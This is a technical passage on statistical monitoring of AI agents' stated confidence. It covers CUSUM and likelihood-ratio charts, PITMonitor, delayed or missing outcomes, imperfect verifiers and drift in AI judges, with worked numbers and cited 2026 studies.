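The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart deals with both problems. It keeps a running total of c − y, minus an allowance k for each task, and the total never falls below zero. Suppose an agent always states a confidence of 0.8 and k is 0.1. Each failure adds 0.7 and each success subtracts 0.3. While 80% of tasks succeed, the total tends to fall by 0.1 per task and keeps returning to zero. If the success rate drops to 50%, the total rises by 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2 per task on average.

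The average run length of such a chart is the mean number of tasks until a false alarm while calibration is intact, and the detection delay is the mean number of tasks between a real change and the alarm.

| Alarm limit | Average delay after the drop to 50% | Guaranteed average run length | Approximate true average run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 20 tasks | about 65 tasks | 900 tasks |
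| 8 | about 40 tasks | about 4,200 tasks | 60,000 tasks |

The guarantee comes from a theorem in Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*. For a limit h, the average run length is at least e^(ωh), where ω here is the positive solution of

0.2e^(0.7ω) + 0.8e^(−0.3ω) = 1

or about 1.04. The last column is an approximate calculation for this particular chart, and it shows how cautious the guarantee is. The theorem also limits the average delay, to about 27 tasks for a limit of 4 and 47 for a limit of 8.

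Doubling the limit doubles the delay but makes false alarms dozens of times rarer. An agent that does 100 tasks a day would set off a false alarm about every nine days with a limit of 4, and less than once a year with a limit of 8. But with the higher limit, users would see about six more unexpected failures each time the agent lost calibration. The higher limit is probably better unless each failure does a lot of harm. If real losses of calibration are rarer than false alarms, most alarms will be false, just as precision falls when failures are rare.

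The allowance acts as a tolerance, usually set to half the smallest change worth catching quickly, which here is 20 percentage points. If the success rate settled at 75%, the total would still tend to fall, so the chart would seldom raise an alarm.

A monitor that only counts errors would miss some of the changes this chart detects. Suppose an update raises the agent's confidence from 0.8 to 0.95 while it still succeeds on 80% of tasks. The error rate stays the same, but the chart's total climbs by 0.05 per task. If tasks instead become harder and confidence falls in step with the success rate, an error monitor would raise an alarm, while the CUSUM chart would correctly raise none.

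### When failures come together

These figures apply when tasks succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that tasks come in projects of six that all succeed or all fail together. The agent is still calibrated if 80% of projects succeed, but one failed project adds 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 to the total, enough to set off an alarm at a limit of 4. One project in five fails, so a false alarm comes every 30 tasks on average, well short of the guaranteed 65.

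*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that it is hard to justify treating observations as independent when language models are in use, because people adapt to earlier replies, tools create feedback and information sources change. The paper still recommends this kind of monitoring but reports no experiments. One remedy is to count each project as a single observation, although collecting enough data for the chart then takes longer. Heinrichs's method instead estimates how strongly the errors depend on one another over time and widens the alarm limit accordingly.

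### Weighing each failure by its probability

The simple chart treats confidence minus outcome as the evidence. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, replace it with a likelihood ratio. The user first describes the loss of calibration to look for, using a curve that turns a stated confidence c into a changed success rate g:

g = δc^γ / (δc^γ + (1 − c)^γ)

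Here δ multiplies the odds of success, and γ stretches or shrinks the differences between confidences. If both are 1, g equals c. A success adds ln(g / c) to the total, and a failure adds ln((1 − g) / (1 − c)). As before, the total never falls below zero. The table compares the two charts when δ is ½, which means the real odds of success are half the stated odds.

| Stated confidence | Simple chart: failure | Simple chart: success | Likelihood chart: failure | Likelihood chart: success |
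|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | +0.89 | −0.11 | +0.68 | −0.01 |
| 0.80 | +0.70 | −0.30 | +0.51 | −0.18 |
| 0.50 | +0.40 | −0.60 | +0.29 | −0.41 |

At a confidence of 0.99, one failure is canceled by about eight successes in the simple chart and almost 70 in the likelihood chart. The second figure makes more sense because a calibrated agent would fail only one such task in a hundred.

Changing γ lets the chart detect miscalibration that leaves the average confidence and the overall success rate unchanged, which neither the simple chart nor an error monitor would detect. Suppose a calibrated agent states a confidence of 0.9 on half its tasks and 0.1 on the other half. If γ falls to ½, the first half succeed 75% of the time and the second half 25%. The overall success rate and the average confidence are both still 50%, but every stated confidence is off by 15 percentage points.

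With a fixed limit, the false alarm rate would depend on the mix of confidence levels, so Franck and colleagues recalculate the limit at each step. They simulate thousands of outcomes as if the stated probabilities were correct and see how high the total would go. They set the limit so that a calibrated model exceeds it with a fixed probability α at that step, given no earlier alarm. The average run length should therefore be 1/α.

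With α at 0.005 and one prediction at a time, simulated charts had average run lengths of 225 and 234, a little above the intended 200. But a tenth of the runs had a false alarm within about 40 predictions. When the researchers halved the real odds of success, the alarm came after 38 predictions on average. The charts were designed to detect exactly that change, so delays would probably be longer in practice.

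The researchers also tested the chart on a neural network that classified small images as vehicles or animals. The network's raw scores were far too extreme. A score of 99% meant only about a 66% chance of a vehicle, according to the curve fitted to the scores, so the researchers recalibrated the scores before monitoring them. They had left birds and planes out of training and recalibration, and the first 3,500 monitored images contained none. From image 3,501, half the images showed a bird or a plane, and the chart raised an alarm at image 3,533.

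That was a sudden, large change, and the chart had to be set to monitor the right direction to detect it. Of four charts with different settings, two detected the change and two missed it. Running all four would be safer but would produce more false alarms.

### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. PITMonitor, which Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, introduced, instead limits the chance that this ever happens. It is designed for forecasts of continuous quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature. Each forecast gives a probability for every range of values, and the monitor works in four steps:

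1. When the true value arrives, it records the probability U that the forecast had given to values no higher than that one.
2. It ranks U among all the values of U so far. If calibration hasn't changed, every rank is equally likely.
3. It bets on where the next rank will fall, based on where earlier ones fell. The payout e averages 1 if nothing has changed.
4. It updates its evidence by the rule M(new) = e × (M(old) + 1/(t(t + 1))), where t is the number of forecasts so far. The added fraction allows for a change starting at any time.

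The alarm goes off when M reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5% by Ville's inequality, however often anyone checks M.

Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 forecasts before a change and 2,500 after it. It raised false alarms in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in the other 96.2%. The average delay was 77 forecasts for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the data and spread.

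ADWIN, an older method that compares averages over windows of varying length, did better here. It had delays of 27, 27 and 115 forecasts and false alarms in only 0.9% of streams, although it has no guarantee for longer streams. Two monitors that count large errors, DDM and HDDM_A, detected only 22% and 52.5% of the spreading changes. Page–Hinkley, a CUSUM chart under another name, raised false alarms in 99.6% of streams. Farran used the software's default settings, so this result mainly shows that a limit must suit the data.

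In principle, PITMonitor can also detect a forecaster that becomes overconfident while its accuracy stays the same, for instance by stating margins of error that are too narrow. The experiments don't isolate this case. The monitor detects only changes, so it wouldn't flag an agent that had been 30 points overconfident from the start, but it might flag one whose calibration improved. It also reacts more slowly to a change that follows a long stable period.

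An agent's outcomes are only 0 or 1, so the method would need adapting. At a confidence of 0.8, for example, U could be a random number between 0 and 0.2 after a failure and between 0.2 and 1 after a success. Farran doesn't test this adaptation.

### What to do after an alarm

Franck and colleagues advise against recalibrating without looking for the cause, which could be a new model version, different conditions or a new kind of task.

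*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses two tests to narrow down the cause of a calibration loss in a model that predicts which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. The first tracks whether the total number of early repayments matches the predictions. The second takes that total as given and tests whether the borrowers with higher scores are still the ones who repay early. On US mortgage data from 2016 to 2025, the first test raised an alarm for both versions of the model. The main version of the second test raised none, but a more sensitive version, which looks for any change in the relationship between scores and early repayment, did.

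For an agent, the first kind of alarm would mean that confidence is too high or too low overall, which a new calibration set can fix. The second would mean that confidence no longer separates easy tasks from hard ones in the same way, so someone should check whether the signal is still useful.

Recalibration may not need much data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work in which 50 labelled examples restored most of a model's calibration after a change. Still, a success rate estimated from 50 tasks is typically off by six or seven percentage points, so a small correction could easily be noise.

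### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

Every chart in this section needs task outcomes, which may take weeks to arrive. If an agent does 50 tasks a day and each outcome takes two weeks, the agent will finish 700 tasks after an update before the first of their outcomes reaches the chart. A detection delay of 20 or 40 tasks adds little to that wait.

Failures may also become known sooner than successes. Suppose customers complain within a day, but a task counts as a success only after 30 days without a complaint. If the team enters outcomes as they arrive, a new agent's chart will show only failures for the first month, and the sixth failure will set off an alarm if the limit is 4. Waiting 30 days before entering any task avoids this but makes the delay longer.

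Missing outcomes can hide a real change. If only half of the failures lead to complaints and the team counts silence as success, a true success rate of 50% will look like 75%. For the agent with a confidence of 0.8, the total would still tend to fall, so the chart would probably miss the change for a long time.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) explains that cases with known outcomes are not a random sample if earlier decisions determined which outcomes became known. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) shows when this distorts calibration. If a team chooses which tasks to check using only the stated confidence, its calibration estimates at each confidence level are still correct, but they will be wrong if the choice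 depends on the outcome itself, as it does with complaints.

An alarm that sends only low-confidence work to a reviewer provides no information about confident failures. Checking a random 10% of all tasks would provide some, but collecting 20 checked outcomes would take about 200 tasks.

### Outcomes from an imperfect verifier

A verifier gives its verdict immediately, but its errors make a real change look smaller. Suppose it accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures. When the true success rate falls from 80% to 50%, the share of tasks it accepts falls only from 78% to 60%. The total in the example rises by 0.1 per task instead of 0.2, so the alarm takes about twice as long to go off.

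Many verifiers are much worse. The code reviewers that Cuadron and Gupta tested rejected wrong work at most 15 percentage points more often than correct work. With such a reviewer, a 30-point fall in the success rate would lower its approval rate by at most 4.5 points, which is less than the allowance.

The verifier can change too. In Li's experiments, switching an AI judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most of its average scores for the same work by 0.02 to 0.07. Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of items with human scores and have the current judge rescore one of them at regular intervals. The product can't affect these items, so any change in their scores must come from the judge.

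Using 200 such items and rescoring one for every five new items, this method detected the version change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset. The method was unreliable with too few checks. In a test with an artificial shift in the judge's scores, it wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs when it used 50 items and rescored one for every 20 new items.

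### Confidence that hardly varies

If an agent gives the same confidence every time, c − y changes only when the outcome does, and the CUSUM chart becomes an ordinary error monitor. Xu's second test would not work, because it needs tasks with different scores. This is a realistic problem, since Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate before coding tasks was 99%, and a service agent that says "done" effectively reports 100% each time.

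The likelihood chart doesn't work for a confidence of exactly 1. The curve leaves that confidence at 1, so a success adds 0 to the score and a failure adds ln(0 / 0), which is undefined. Replacing the 1 with the agent's past success rate on such tasks avoids this. But if confidence never varies, the chart can then show only that the success rate has changed, not whether the agent got worse or its tasks got harder.

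### Little evidence from agents so far

Franck and colleagues' chart was built for classifiers and Farran's monitor for forecasts. No published trial seems to have used either to monitor an agent's stated confidence over many tasks. Researchers have used CUSUM charts on language models for other purposes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses them to detect unusual behaviour within a run, and *Many Steps into One* (2026) uses them to decide when an agent should stop reusing stored reasoning.

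*ToolChain-CRC* simulated an agent whose tools and information sources became less reliable. After the change, the measured risk of failure was 10.4% for a method that scored only the final answer and 1.3% for one that scored the whole trajectory. Adding drift monitoring and related adjustments reduced the risk further, to 0.6%, so most of the improvement came from scoring the trajectory.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested CUSUM and other detectors on conversations in which three older language models had to track changing quantities, such as warehouse stock, over 100 turns. The detectors monitored accuracy, the agreement between repeated answers, and the coherence and similarity of the reasoning. They mostly failed. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within roughly 20 turns, before the detectors had a normal period for comparison. For GPT-4o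 mini, the reasoning in repeated attempts became slightly more alike as accuracy collapsed, because the model reasoned consistently from a wrong count. The models were not asked for their confidence, so the study doesn't show that calibration charts fail.

The study's findings on sample size apply to calibration charts. In simulations, accuracy had to fall by about 50 percentage points for a single conversation to give an 80% chance of detecting the fall within 33 turns. Combining six conversations reduced the required fall to 20 points, and combining 18 reduced it to 10.

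Pooling different kinds of tasks can also hide a change. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic did. An operator could run one chart for each kind of task, but this would lengthen the delay. By Darabi and colleagues' formula, an operator with ten charts would have to raise each limit in the earlier example by about 2.2 to keep the same guaranteed run length, adding about 11 tasks to the delay. Each chart would also receive only its own share of the tasks.

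An operator with records from a period of good calibration can measure the false alarm rate directly. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) does this for text by running its detector over passages without errors and dividing the number of tokens by the number of alarms. The same calculation works with tasks in place of tokens, and would show whether clustered failures make the theoretical figures too optimistic.
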